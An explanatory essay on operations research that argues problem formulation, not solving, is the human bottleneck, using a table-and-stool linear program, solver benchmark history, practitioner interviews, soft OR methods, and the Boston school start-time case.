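# Problem formulation as the human bottleneck in operations research and mathematical optimization

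## What an optimization model contains and what a solver does with it

Operations research uses mathematics to help people decide things such as what to produce, whom to put on which shift, or which routes to drive. Much of it rests on mathematical optimization, which means choosing the best option from a very large set when limits rule most of the set out. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) gives the typical case of a company deciding which warehouses to open and how to route its deliveries to meet demand at the lowest cost. People first write the decision as a mathematical model. Practitioners use the word "formulation" for both this step and the finished model. Software called a solver then searches for the model's best solution.

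George Dantzig developed the simplex method, the best known in the field, after he took his doctorate in 1946 and became a mathematical adviser to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted ways to allocate limited resources across hundreds or thousands of variables. Practical implementations followed at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, at first on a calculator that took its program from punched cards (Fourer, 2012, *On the Evolution of Optimization Modeling Systems*). Nearly 80 years after Dantzig devised it, the method is among the most widely used tools for decisions about allocating limited resources, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025).

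### The parts of a model

Take a workshop that makes tables and stools. A table earns 30 and takes two hours on a machine and one hour of finishing. A stool earns 20 and takes one hour of each. The week has 100 machine hours and 80 finishing hours. Writing x for the number of tables and y for the number of stools, the model is:

```
maximize     30x + 20y
subject to   2x + y ≤ 100    (machine hours)
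              x + y ≤ 80     (finishing hours)
              x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0
```

The unknowns x and y are the decision variables, the quantities somebody has to choose. The objective is the expression to maximize, though it could equally be a cost to minimize. The inequalities are the constraints, and the numbers 30, 20, 2, 1, 100 and 80 are the data. In *Production Models*, Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (2003) keep the data separate from the model, which they write in symbols as a set of products with a profit and a production rate for each. One symbolic model covers any number of specific problems, or instances, and stays the same length whether the workshop makes two products or 42.

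The last line of the model rules out making a negative number of stools. As Fourer and colleagues remark of the same line in their own example, a person reading the story assumes this, but the modeler has to spell it out for a computer.

Any pair of values for x and y is called a solution, even if it violates the constraints. A feasible solution satisfies every constraint, and an optimal solution is a feasible one that is at least as good as every other feasible solution. If no solution satisfies all the constraints, the model is infeasible.

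This model is a linear program (LP), which means that the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add up the results, and that the variables may take fractional values. By making the model linear, the modeler assumes that the workshop's fiftieth stool earns as much as the first and takes just as long to make.

### How the simplex method finds the best corner

With two variables, the problem can be drawn on a graph. Each constraint is a straight line with the permitted plans on one side, and together the lines enclose a region with four corners: no tables or stools, 50 tables and no stools, 20 tables and 60 stools, and 80 stools and no tables. Plans that earn the same profit also lie on a straight line. As that line moves toward higher profit, the last point where it touches the region is a corner, or a whole edge with its two corners if the line is parallel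 to that edge. A search for the optimum therefore needs to check only the corners.

The simplex method moves from one corner to a better one next to it. It can start at the corner where the workshop makes nothing. Tables earn more apiece than stools, so the method follows the edge that adds tables until the machine hours run out, at 50 tables and a profit of 1,500. The next edge runs along the machine limit and exchanges tables for stools. Each additional stool uses the machine time of half a table, so it brings in 20 and gives up 15, a net gain of 5. Profit rises along this edge until the finishing hours run out too, at 20 tables and 60 stools, for a profit of 1,800. The edge beyond that corner swaps tables for stools one for one, which loses 10 each time. The method therefore stops, because in a linear program a corner with no better neighbor is the best point in the region.

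To confirm this, we can multiply the machine constraint and the finishing constraint each by 10 and add them. The left side becomes 30x + 20y, which is the profit, and the right side becomes 1,800, so no feasible plan can earn more. Fourer and colleagues call the two multipliers marginal values, though they are also known as dual values or shadow prices. Each measures how much the optimum would improve if its constraint were relaxed slightly. Here, one more hour of either machine or finishing time would add 10 to the profit.

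Real models have too many corners to list. A hundred variables, each free to range between 0 and 1, already give 2 to the power of 100 corners. The simplex method usually visits a tiny fraction of them, but in 1972 mathematicians proved that on some problems its running time could grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Theorists spent half a century trying to explain the gap between that result and the method's speed in practice. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding a little randomness to the problem reduces the running time to a polynomial, meaning the number of constraints raised to a fixed power. In 2025 Sophie Huiberts and Eleon Bach lowered that polynomial considerably and proved that this kind of analysis could not lower it further.

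Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that papers OpenAI released on November 24, 2026, settled the two largest open questions about linear programming. One paper disproves the conjecture that a path of polynomially many edges joins any two corners. A simplex method that moves only from one exact corner to another therefore cannot be guaranteed to finish in a polynomial number of steps. The other paper gives a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programs, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on the number of digits in the data.

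Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects the disproof to have little practical effect. The smallest shape in the construction has a number of dimensions written as a 1 followed by 10^19 zeros, and the simplex codes used in practice differ from the textbook version. For example, they shift the limits or costs by tiny amounts, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that shifting the limits makes polynomial running time possible. Even the best possible algorithm would still return 20 tables and 60 stools for the workshop.

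### Whole numbers and branch-and-bound

That answer came out in whole numbers by luck. If a table took four machine hours instead of two, the best plan would be 6⅔ tables and 73⅓ stools, worth 1,666⅔. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives 7 tables and 73 stools, which need 101 machine hours, one more than the shop has. Rounding both figures down gives a feasible plan worth 1,640, but it isn't the best whole-number plan.

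An integer program, or mixed-integer program (MIP), is a linear model in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. Very often these variables can only be 0 or 1, as in the decision whether to open a warehouse. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) describes the core algorithm, branch-and-bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program that remains, called the LP relaxation. Because the relaxation allows every whole-number plan as well as fractional ones, its optimum is an upper limit on what any whole-number plan can earn. How close that limit is to the best whole-number plan depends on how the modeler wrote the constraints. If the relaxation's solution already meets the whole-number requirement, the solver stops. Otherwise it picks a variable that should be whole but has a fractional value,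 and splits the problem in two.

In the workshop's case, one branch requires x ≤ 6 and the other x ≥ 7. This loses no whole-number plan, because none has a number of tables strictly between 6 and 7. The branch with at most six tables has a whole-number optimum of 6 tables and 74 stools, worth 1,660. The branch with at least seven tables can reach at most 1,650, so the solver discards it without looking further, and 1,660 is the answer. In a larger model, the branches would keep splitting into a tree that may have millions of nodes, and discarding branches in this way keeps the search manageable.

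*Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) describes how solvers also add constraints of their own, called cutting planes, which remove part of the relaxed region but no whole-number plans. The workshop needs only one. Adding a third of the machine constraint, now 4x + y ≤ 100, to two thirds of the finishing constraint gives 2x + y ≤ 86⅔. The numbers of tables and stools are whole, so 2x + y is also whole and cannot exceed 86. With 2x + y ≤ 86 in the model, the solution to the linear program is 6 tables and 74 stools, so the solver does not need to branch.

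A commercial solver combines these devices with heuristics, quick procedures that look for good feasible plans without guaranteeing the best one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) divides a run into three phases. In presolve, the solver shrinks and rewrites the model. At the root, it works on the first relaxation with cuts and heuristics. In the tree phase, it branches. Throughout, the solver keeps the best feasible plan found so far, called the incumbent, and compares it with the bound from the relaxations. When the gap falls within a set tolerance, the solver stops and reports the incumbent as optimal.

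Integer programs are NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as they grow. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025), which deals with deciding which power plants to run and when, observes that branch-and-bound still often performs well. Lawless and colleagues say current algorithms can handle problems with millions of variables and constraints, though many real problems remain too large to solve exactly.

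### A limit nobody wrote down

In the original workshop example, each table takes two machine hours and the plan is to make 20 tables and 60 stools. The plan goes to the shop floor, and at the end of the week the workshop learns that its customers will take only 40 stools.

The tables bring in 600 and the 40 stools that sell bring in 800, for a total of 1,400 instead of the 1,800 the model predicted. That total excludes the cost of making and disposing of the 20 surplus stools. Adding the missing constraint, y ≤ 40, and solving again moves the optimum to x = 30 and y = 40, worth 1,700. (As before, the proof combines constraints, since 15 times the machine constraint plus 5 times the sales limit gives 30x + 20y ≤ 1,700.) The omission therefore cost the workshop 300, even though the solver found the true optimum of the model it was given in both runs.

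The first model got both the plan and the value of an extra finishing hour wrong. It put that value at 10, so a manager who trusted the figure might have paid someone 8 for an hour of overtime. In the corrected model, an extra finishing hour is worth nothing because the best plan uses only 70 of the 80 available. An extra machine hour is worth 15.

If the modeler had forgotten both limits on hours, profit could have risen indefinitely and the solver would have reported the model as unbounded. Forgetting the sales limit produced no such warning. It is a silent formulation error, one that leaves a model running normally while it solves the wrong problem. Fourer and colleagues caution that a model may run without error messages, and the solver may report an "optimal solution", when the answer is plainly wrong or meaningless. In their textbook example, they add a third product to a small steel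 mill's model, and the optimal plan earns $196,400 a week but stops making one of the other two products. No real mill would close a product line to raise one week's profit. When they add minimum quantities to meet sales commitments, the optimum drops to about $194,829, but the plan is better advice for the mill.

A better search method could not have caught the workshop's error either. Fourer writes that the modeler has a structured idea of the problem, while the solver receives a list of coefficients in a form that suits fast processing. The workshop's list consists of the profits 30 and 20, the hours 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the limits 100 and 80. It doesn't include the fact that y counts stools, or that stools need buyers. The shopkeepers, and perhaps a sales clerk, knew that shops would buy no more than 40 stools, and somebody had to ask them.

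### Who supplies the knowledge of people

Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and identified six stages in a project: elicitation, data processing, formulation, implementation, validation and deployment. Elicitation means finding out what the people concerned want, what limits them and what they know. In the workshop, it would have raised the question of demand. Data processing would get the figure of 40 from the order book, formulation turns it into y ≤ 40, and implementation puts that line into code. During validation, someone who knows the trade objects to a plan for 60 stools, and in deployment the model goes into weekly use. Practitioners often move back and forth among these stages. One transportation analyst told the interviewers that "99% of the time" the customer finds something missing from the model.

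The solver does none of this asking, which some AI safety researchers find attractive. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use the term "human model" for a system's internal representation of people's preferences, judgments or behavior, such as a learned predictor of what people will approve. They argue for more work on powerful AI systems without human models, partly because if a system has no information about what looks good to people, a design that looks good to them is better evidence that the design is good.

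A human-blind solver is a problem-solving system that receives formal problems and has no human model. The software that solved the workshop's linear program is a modest example, since it used the number 40 correctly without any representation of a customer.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that, under such a design, a human or another system without a human model must still turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people. They add that explicit specifications usually omit things people care about. Operations research has divided the work this way since Dantzig's day, with modelers drawing on extensive knowledge of people to formulate problems for solvers that have none. Its experience is directly relevant to who would supply that knowledge under such proposals, and how much effort it would take.

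## The evidence that formulating costs more than solving

In a 1980 passage that Fourer quotes, Krabek, Sjoquist and Sommer, who developed a linear programming system at a major computer manufacturer, wrote that managing the data, building the model, and reporting and analyzing the results cost far more than running the optimizer. Their users' most pressing need was not a solver twice as fast on a machine at half the price. Larger models would have been useful, but users found them unmanageable. The developers believed that "anything that can be formulated and understood can be optimized" at a fairly modest cost.

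Fourer recalls that other well-placed observers felt the same way, and he presents modeling languages as the field's response. The developers were speaking from experience, though, and the passage gives no figures for hours or budgets. People who call formulation the bottleneck may also mean different things, each of which needs its own evidence: that it takes a lot of time or money, that it requires a rare skill, or that it limits which problems people solve.

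A step can take a lot of time or money without being the bottleneck. In the workshop's corrected plan, finishing takes 70 hours a week, but the limit is machine hours. Similarly, formulation could take most of a project's budget while slow solvers or missing data determined which problems a company could tackle. A step that takes a lot of time or money may also be long and tedious rather than skilled.

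### How much faster solvers have become

Solving may already have been cheap in 1980, and it has become much faster since. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier measurements of solver speed and adds new ones. For linear programs, it cites a study of the period from 1987 to 2001 by Robert Bixby, later chief executive of the solver company Gurobi. Bixby found that faster machines had made solving about a thousand times faster, and that better algorithms had contributed another factor of a thousand. A model that would have taken a year to solve at the start of that period took less than 30 seconds by the end.

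For integer programs, the measured speedup depends heavily on which solver versions and which models the researchers compared. Most of the early studies used CPLEX, a commercial solver now owned by IBM. The speedups below are geometric means that compare one generation of software with another.

| Software compared | Test models | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, 1997 and 2002 (Bixby and colleagues) | 758 integer programs | 12 |
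| CPLEX, 1991 and 2007 (Lodi) | 1,734 integer programs | 68 |
| CPLEX, 2002 and 2012 (Achterberg and Wunderling) | 2,928 integer programs | 4.7 |
| Best of several solvers, about 2001 and 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 105 integer programs | 50 |
| Best of several solvers, about 2001 and 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 56 linear programs | 9 |

Speedups varied widely around these averages. In the comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions, the newer version was an average of 528 times faster on the models that had taken the older one more than 27 hours to solve.

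Koch and colleagues ran old and new software on the same modern computer and compared the fastest solver from each period on each problem. Separate tests showed that hardware had become about 20 times faster over the two decades. Multiplying the software and hardware gains gives a total speedup of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for integer programs, the latter enough to cut a 15-minute run to less than a second. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) puts the combined gain for integer programs since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude.

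The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues count the others separately, using the 240 problems in the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, a public library of integer programs. The old solvers could not finish 149 of them in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve those 149.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports a much steeper figure from a reanalysis of Bixby's data on 1,892 integer programs. With hardware held fixed, solver speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of roughly 700,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from hardware over the same period. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2016) cites a similar estimate of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015. Hernandez and Brown point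 out that Bixby designed the benchmark while running Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. However, the benchmark stopped every run at 30,000 seconds, which understated the gains by making the early, weaker versions look better than they were.

At that rate, solvers would have sped up by a factor of about 28,000 over the 16 years in Lodi's comparison, rather than 68. Koch and colleagues show that the scoring method can easily produce such gaps. With a time limit of one hour, their solvers showed a speedup of 37 on the MIPLIB set. Raising the limit to 24 hours increased the speedup to 335, and counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit increased it to 8,125. No single multiplier therefore describes solver progress, though every version of the calculation shows a large gain.

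### Where solvers stand in 2026

*Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) gives results from a long-running public benchmark, in slides that now extend to March 2026. With a limit of two hours per problem, the commercial solver COPT solved 219 of the 240 MIPLIB problems, and HiGHS, a leading open-source solver, solved 162.

Several of the best-known solvers are missing from Mittelmann's benchmarks. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi presented a comparison on 99 selected problems that put it well ahead of its two main rivals, CPLEX and Xpress, and attributed the comparison to Mittelmann's benchmark. Gurobi apologized, but the owners of both rivals withdrew. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi also left in August 2024. Gurobi said it left because many of the test sets were too small and the organizers lacked the resources to detect solvers tuned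 to the test problems.

Many commercial licenses also forbid customers to publish comparisons. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) avoids this restriction by pooling COPT, CPLEX and Xpress and reporting only the best, average and worst results of the three. In the October 2026 results, each solver had ten minutes for each of 233 MIPLIB problems. At least one of the three commercial solvers proved optimality on 212 problems, while HiGHS did so on 128 and cuOpt, an open-source solver that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), on 86.

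Yet cuOpt found a feasible plan for 232 of the 233, as many as the commercial pool. GAMS argues that many businesses mainly need a good plan quickly and can do without proof that it is optimal. Its benchmark therefore also measures how far each solver's best plan so far falls short of the optimum, averaged over the ten minutes, with zero as a perfect score. On the same type of chip, cuOpt's score improved from 0.0887 in the spring to 0.0088 in October.

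GPUs have changed linear programming too. They suit methods that consist mostly of multiplying a matrix by a vector, which they can do in parallel, whereas the simplex method runs in sequence. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) reports speedups of 2.5 to 6.8 times over an earlier GPU solver. The average advantage over conventional processors is small. On 65 linear programs in Mittelmann's benchmark, COPT averaged 21 seconds with a GPU and 25 without one. The gain is clearer on giant models. On a newer GPU, COPT solved a linear program with 202 million variables in 748 seconds. CPLEX needed 139 days in 2009 to solve a different one with 29 million variables, according to Koch and colleagues.

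Many integer programs nevertheless remain hard. In April 2024, MIPLIB moved 30 problems from its hard list to its easy one, but it also recorded better plans for 44 others, so the best plans previously known for those 44 had not been optimal. In 2018 MIRPLib, a library of models for routing ships and managing the stocks they carry, reported that commercial solvers still struggled with its larger problems and, on four of them, produced far worse plans than purpose-built algorithms did. Gurobi (2017) observed that slow linear programs still blocked about 2% of integer ones, even though practitioners regard linear programming as a solved problem.

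So the developers' 1980 remark was too broad if they meant it to cover integer programs. People could formulate and understand many models that no solver could optimize then or for decades afterward.

### What practitioners say takes the time

Faster solvers make formulation a larger share of the total only if formulation has not sped up as well. The most direct evidence on whether it has comes from Lawless and colleagues, who recorded 654 minutes of interviews with their 15 practitioners. They worked in fields such as manufacturing, logistics, healthcare, defense and education. Each described one or two real projects from start to finish, drew the workflow and marked where it got stuck. All were based in the United States, six were PhD students, and six were recruited through the researchers' personal connections.

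Delays began at elicitation, because clients arrived with vague or contradictory descriptions of what they wanted. Four participants said this stage was among the longest or hardest parts of a project. The relevant knowledge was scattered among managers, engineers and end users, and people with hands-on experience could be hard to reach. Sometimes it became clear during discussions that the client needed to change a business process rather than optimize.

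Participants complained most about data processing. An applied mathematician in transportation and a PhD student in logistics each estimated that cleaning and preparing data took 70% of their time. A data scientist in manufacturing said that 70% of the code was devoted to handling data. Clients kept their records in several places or on top of old systems, often without documentation. Getting permission to see even a sample could delay a project, and one participant had to wait for a colleague to prepare test data.

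At the formulation stage, the requirements kept changing. Participants described months of revision and work that exceeded the customer's budget. During implementation, they had ordinary programming problems, such as files saved to the wrong place. Several also adjusted solver settings by trial and error because they could not understand the documentation. During validation, developers lacked realistic test cases and sometimes wrote programs to generate them.

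Some obstacles appeared only at deployment. One team learned late that another company's platform could not display the results of the team's model. In a healthcare project, the staff did not use Python or a commercial solver, so the developers rebuilt the model in Excel and accepted an approximation.

Lawless and colleagues draw two broader conclusions, one about data and one about dialogue. The first is that data in these projects helped shape the models as well as supplying their numbers. A company's records could determine whether a model used daily, weekly or monthly planning periods, and a gap in the records could force the developers to reconsider the problem itself. One consultant therefore recommended starting with the data before thinking about the model.

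Developers also kept talking with stakeholders throughout. Stakeholders could rarely list all their requirements in advance, but they could see what was wrong with a draft schedule. Sample schedules, maps and small examples gave them something to react to. These conversations took a lot of time, and they also determined whether anyone would use the result. One participant warned that if stakeholders are left behind, "they have zero trust in the model."

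This constant movement between stages makes it hard to say where a project's time goes. A meeting about a missing column of data may end with a new constraint, and it is not obvious which stage that hour belongs to. Lawless and colleagues relied on recollection rather than timesheets. The 70% figure is two people's estimate for their own work, so it can't be taken as the share for the whole field.

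### Modeling work that slow solvers create

Solving affects how long formulating takes, because modelers spend some of their time working around the solver's limits. In the interviews, one participant's first model for a problem in education ran for more than 24 hours, so the team broke it into smaller stages and added heuristics. One version of the consultant's model took 48 hours per run, which made changes very hard to test, so the consultant reworked it to run faster. Another participant dropped some of the constraints to get any usable plan. An analyst in transportation said that a real-time application with millions of variables needs a heuristic from the start.

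A timesheet would record most of the hours spent working around a slow solver as formulation or implementation, yet a fast enough solver would have made them unnecessary. The solver's running time therefore understates how much time a slow solver adds to a project. If data work really does take 70% of a project, making everything else instantaneous would shorten the project by only 30%. A faster solver alone would save some part of that 30%, depending on how much of the modeling consists of workarounds, and the interviews do not provide that figure.

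In other projects, a faster solver would not have helped. Stakeholders often agreed on a time budget in advance, such as 15 minutes for a monthly plan, and once the model ran within it, the developers moved on to other work. A solver ten times faster would have produced the same plan in 90 seconds, with the same constraints missing.

Solver limits also influence which models people write. Koch and colleagues note that modelers rely on what current solvers can do, so test collections contain too few models that solvers cannot handle. For example, a planner who expects a detailed model to run for a week will probably write a cruder one, and only the cruder one can end up in a test collection. High success rates on MIPLIB may therefore exaggerate how well solvers meet the demand.

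### Costly, skilled or limiting

The claim that formulation is costly is the best supported of the three. Practitioners interviewed in the 2020s describe much the same burdens as the developers did in 1980, although solvers improved enormously in between. But the evidence is testimony, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the claim. The 1980 developers had a system to sell, Fourer helped create the modeling language AMPL, and Lawless and Udell have worked on software that uses language models to write formulations. The interviewees build models for a living, and the study included no managers or end users, who might have seen the delays differently.

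These interests would not all bias the evidence in the same direction. The 1980 developers had an optimizer to promote, yet they told readers that a faster one was not what users most needed. The interviewees complained most about cleaning data, which does little to promote their mathematical expertise. The solver figures also involve commercial interests. Bixby ran Gurobi, and Timo Berthold, a coauthor of the 2022 study, worked for the company that owns Xpress. If such ties inflated the speedups, they also inflated the contrast with formulation.

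The interviews are weaker evidence that formulation takes a rare skill. One participant called modeling "quite an art," and several had difficulty turning a client's wishes into mathematics. But three of the 15 had only one or two years of experience with optimization, and participants commonly adapted a published model or textbook example. Sorting out data, the most time-consuming work they reported, takes patience and access to a client's systems more than mathematical talent. To find out how much skill matters, researchers have to give experts and beginners the same problem and watch them work, as in think-aloud experiments.

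The hardest question to settle is whether formulation limits which problems people solve, because the answer depends on what they would optimize if models were easy to build. The 1980 developers were sure that their users would run larger models. The interviews offer some support, such as the formulation work that exceeded its budget, but they also include projects where something else set the limit, such as the 24-hour run and the hospital staff's software. The clearest case of formulation as a limit would be a company that gave up before anyone wrote a model. The interviews would not include such a case, because Lawless and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least one real project, and a solver benchmark would not include it either.

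## Deciding what the problem is before modeling it

A project can go wrong before modeling starts if the people involved settle on the wrong question. Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third kind, giving the right answer to the wrong problem, and thought that young statisticians made this error because universities hardly prepared them for consulting. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as the probability of solving a different problem from the one that needed solving.

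That definition assumes that a right problem exists. One did in the workshop, where nobody would have defended a plan for 60 stools once someone mentioned that shops would take only 40. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that social problems are different. They called them "wicked", as opposed to "tame" problems such as a chess puzzle, where everyone can tell whether a solution works. Anyone who describes a city's crime as a shortage of police or of jobs has already chosen a remedy. Rittel and Webber saw no objective definition of equity and held that talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems makes no sense without severe qualifications.

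Whoever writes the objective of an optimization model decides whose gains count and how much of one person's gain makes up for another's loss. An optimum exists once those choices are made, but no calculation can show whether the people affected accept the choices.

### Ackoff's case against his own field

Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of civilian operations research, told the British OR Society's conference in 1978 that the field was failing. In the published version, *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979), he attacked its reliance on optimization and its pursuit of objectivity, and blamed academics for much of the damage to practice. He wrote that managers "do not solve problems, they manage messes," his term for systems of changing problems that affect one another. Analysts extract separate problems from these messes.

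In *The futures of OR*, Pidd (2001) recounts Ackoff's complaint that practitioners increasingly chose and distorted problems to apply their favorite techniques. Ackoff also objected to what he called "predict and prepare". For example, a company that forecasts demand and then optimizes its deliveries treats demand as given, although its own prices and products help determine it. He wanted organizations to design the future they preferred, and the people concerned to do the planning themselves.

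Looking back after two decades, Pidd thought Ackoff was half right. Pidd agreed that ill-defined strategic questions needed a new approach, and Ackoff had never denied the value of tactical work such as scheduling. But large optimization models had since proved strategically useful in dynamic pricing, which Ackoff's argument left little room for. By then Ackoff had broken with the field and declared it dead. According to a biography by INFORMS, the American professional society, he had more influence in Britain, where several researchers were developing what became known as soft OR, or problem structuring methods. These methods help a group agree on what the problem is before anyone models it.

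### Soft systems methodology in the workshop

Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology starts from a situation that several people find unsatisfactory, often for different reasons. The group first draws a rich picture, an informal sketch of the people involved, their relationships and their worries. The workshop's picture might include an owner who watches the weekly profit and a sales clerk who hears that customers want stools to match their tables. It might also include finishers who worry about short weeks, because the corrected plan of 30 tables and 40 stools uses only 70 of the 80 finishing hours.

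Next, the group writes root definitions. Each is a concise statement of what the workshop does from one point of view. A checklist called CATWOE helps the group complete it. Pidd recommends writing several, because people can legitimately see the same activity in different ways. Here are two for the workshop.

| Element | The owner's view | The sales clerk's view |
|---|---|---|
| Customers: who benefits or suffers | The owner | The shops and their customers |
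| Actors: who does the work | Machinist and finishers | Machinist, finishers and clerk |
| Transformation: what goes in and what comes out | Working hours become profit | Shops' needs become matching furniture |
| Weltanschauung: the outlook that gives this sense | A week is worth what it earns | Shops return to a supplier whose pieces sell together |
| Ownership: who could close it down | The owner | The owner |
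| Environment: limits to accept | Hours available, orders for 40 stools | Hours available, space in the shops |

The choice of definition affects what to measure. When Pidd applied the checklist to the OR Society, viewing it as a service provider meant judging it by the number and satisfaction of its members, while viewing it as an evangelist for the field made outside organizations its customers.

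The group then lists the activities that each definition requires. Under the clerk's definition, somebody has to find out what the shops could sell together, agree on a set, make its pieces on the same schedule, deliver them and check whether the shops reorder. When the group compares this list with what happens now, it finds that nobody asks the shops what they could sell. The clerk only writes down their orders for separate pieces, and the limit of 40 stools came from those orders.

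Suppose the shops would buy sets of one table and four stools at the same prices. Each set takes six machine hours and five finishing hours and earns 110. The workshop could make 16 sets a week, which would earn 1,760 and use all 80 finishing hours. The corrected model's optimum was 1,700, and its constraint y ≤ 40 had excluded this plan of 16 tables and 64 stools. In the last step, the group chooses changes that make sense given the comparison and that people will accept, such as offering sets to two shops for a month. The result is an agreement to act, which may not require a new model.

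### Cognitive maps and strategic choice

Colin Eden's method, Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA), begins with individual interviews. The facilitator turns each person's account into a cognitive map, a network of short phrases with arrows from actions to their expected consequences. On a map about school hours, "start high schools later" might lead to "teenagers sleep longer" and also to "students lose afternoon jobs". The facilitator can follow the arrows forward to find goals and back to find options.

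The facilitator merges the maps by joining phrases that mean the same thing, then looks for clusters, loops and phrases with many links. The group meets to correct the merged map and uses it to agree on goals and actions. Someone who would keep quiet in front of a manager can raise a point in the interview, and the point is then presented to the group anonymously.

John Friend and Allen Hickling designed their strategic choice approach for groups that have to decide something now while much remains uncertain. The work has four modes, which a group can revisit in any order:

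- **Shaping.** Members list the decisions they face and mark which ones affect each other.
- **Designing.** They list a few options for each decision and rule out pairs that cannot go together. Three decisions with three options each give 27 combinations, and ruling out one pair removes three of them. An integer program would express the same rule by requiring two 0-or-1 variables to add up to at most 1.
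- **Comparing.** They judge the remaining combinations on several criteria, without having to merge these into one score.
- **Choosing.** They decide how to handle what they don't know. Doubts about facts call for research, doubts about values for guidance from whoever is politically responsible, and doubts about other organizations' plans for negotiation.

The group leaves with a list of actions to take immediately, inquiries to start, decisions to postpone, and plans for contingencies. An optimizer normally returns a complete plan, including decisions that nobody needs to make yet.

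### Boston's school start times

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for better bus routes. Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT won it with two PhD students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their algorithm assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched buses to the routes. In the summer of 2017 it helped the district cut its fleet by 7%, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The cut removed about 50 buses and saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

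The team then built a model to choose every school's start time. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart, so changing one school's start time can change the cost of the whole fleet. Ito explains in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the district had wanted new start times for decades, but the difficulty of calculating that cost had discouraged it from even considering them. Besides cost, the model accounted for teenagers' sleep, young children's journeys home, special education and equity.

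The proposed schedule did very well on these measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district would save another $12 million a year. Under the old schedule, 39% of white students had the desirable start between 8:00 and 9:00, the highest share of any group. The new schedule would give that start to about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group, law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). But 85% of schools would have to change their times, half of all schools by an hour or more.

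The School Committee approved the schedule unanimously on December 6, 2017, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*. Families then learned that some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and that some parents would have to manage three bus schedules. One father said a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to return to work, as WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* reports. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 testified against the plan at a meeting where protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". On December 22 the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan, saying that it had disrupted family schedules more than officials intended (Associated Press, 2017), but the district kept the new bus routes.

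Ito at first thought the objective was wrong. On the day of the withdrawal, he and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union published an article telling readers to blame the city's choice of priorities rather than the algorithm. There is a good case for this view. Whatever weight the model gave to stability, it did not prevent a schedule that changed start times at most of the city's schools. The researchers could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30. The measure of equity was also open to dispute. The model's users compared how many students in each group would get a good start time, whereas the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights opposed the plan because lower-income families had less flexibility to adjust.

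Ito largely changed his mind after meeting the MIT team. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, though white families made up about 15% of the district's school population. He concluded that the schedule was better for most people and that a vocal minority had defeated it, while families who stood to gain had paid less attention. Goodman likewise writes that "politics killed the algorithm." But a photograph of a protest is weak evidence of what a city's parents think, and Ito's account leaves out the civil rights groups' opposition.

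The district had consulted about 10,000 people and held 17 community meetings, but according to Goodman it had not made clear how the changes would affect students' schedules or let families experiment with the model. A parent could therefore say in the spring that they supported later starts for teenagers, and learn only in December that their seven-year-old would start at 7:15. This was a failure of elicitation as much as of politics, because the consultation missed how much people valued their existing schedules. Asking earlier would not have removed the conflict. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, so any objective would have disappointed somebody.

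### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin, now working with Zhen Lian, changed their approach when San Francisco's school district asked for help in December 2020. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they replaced the detailed bus model with a simpler approximation, which cut the time for a run from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They also looked for schedules that were good enough rather than optimal. Officials could tick boxes in a spreadsheet to impose conditions and see which schedules remained.

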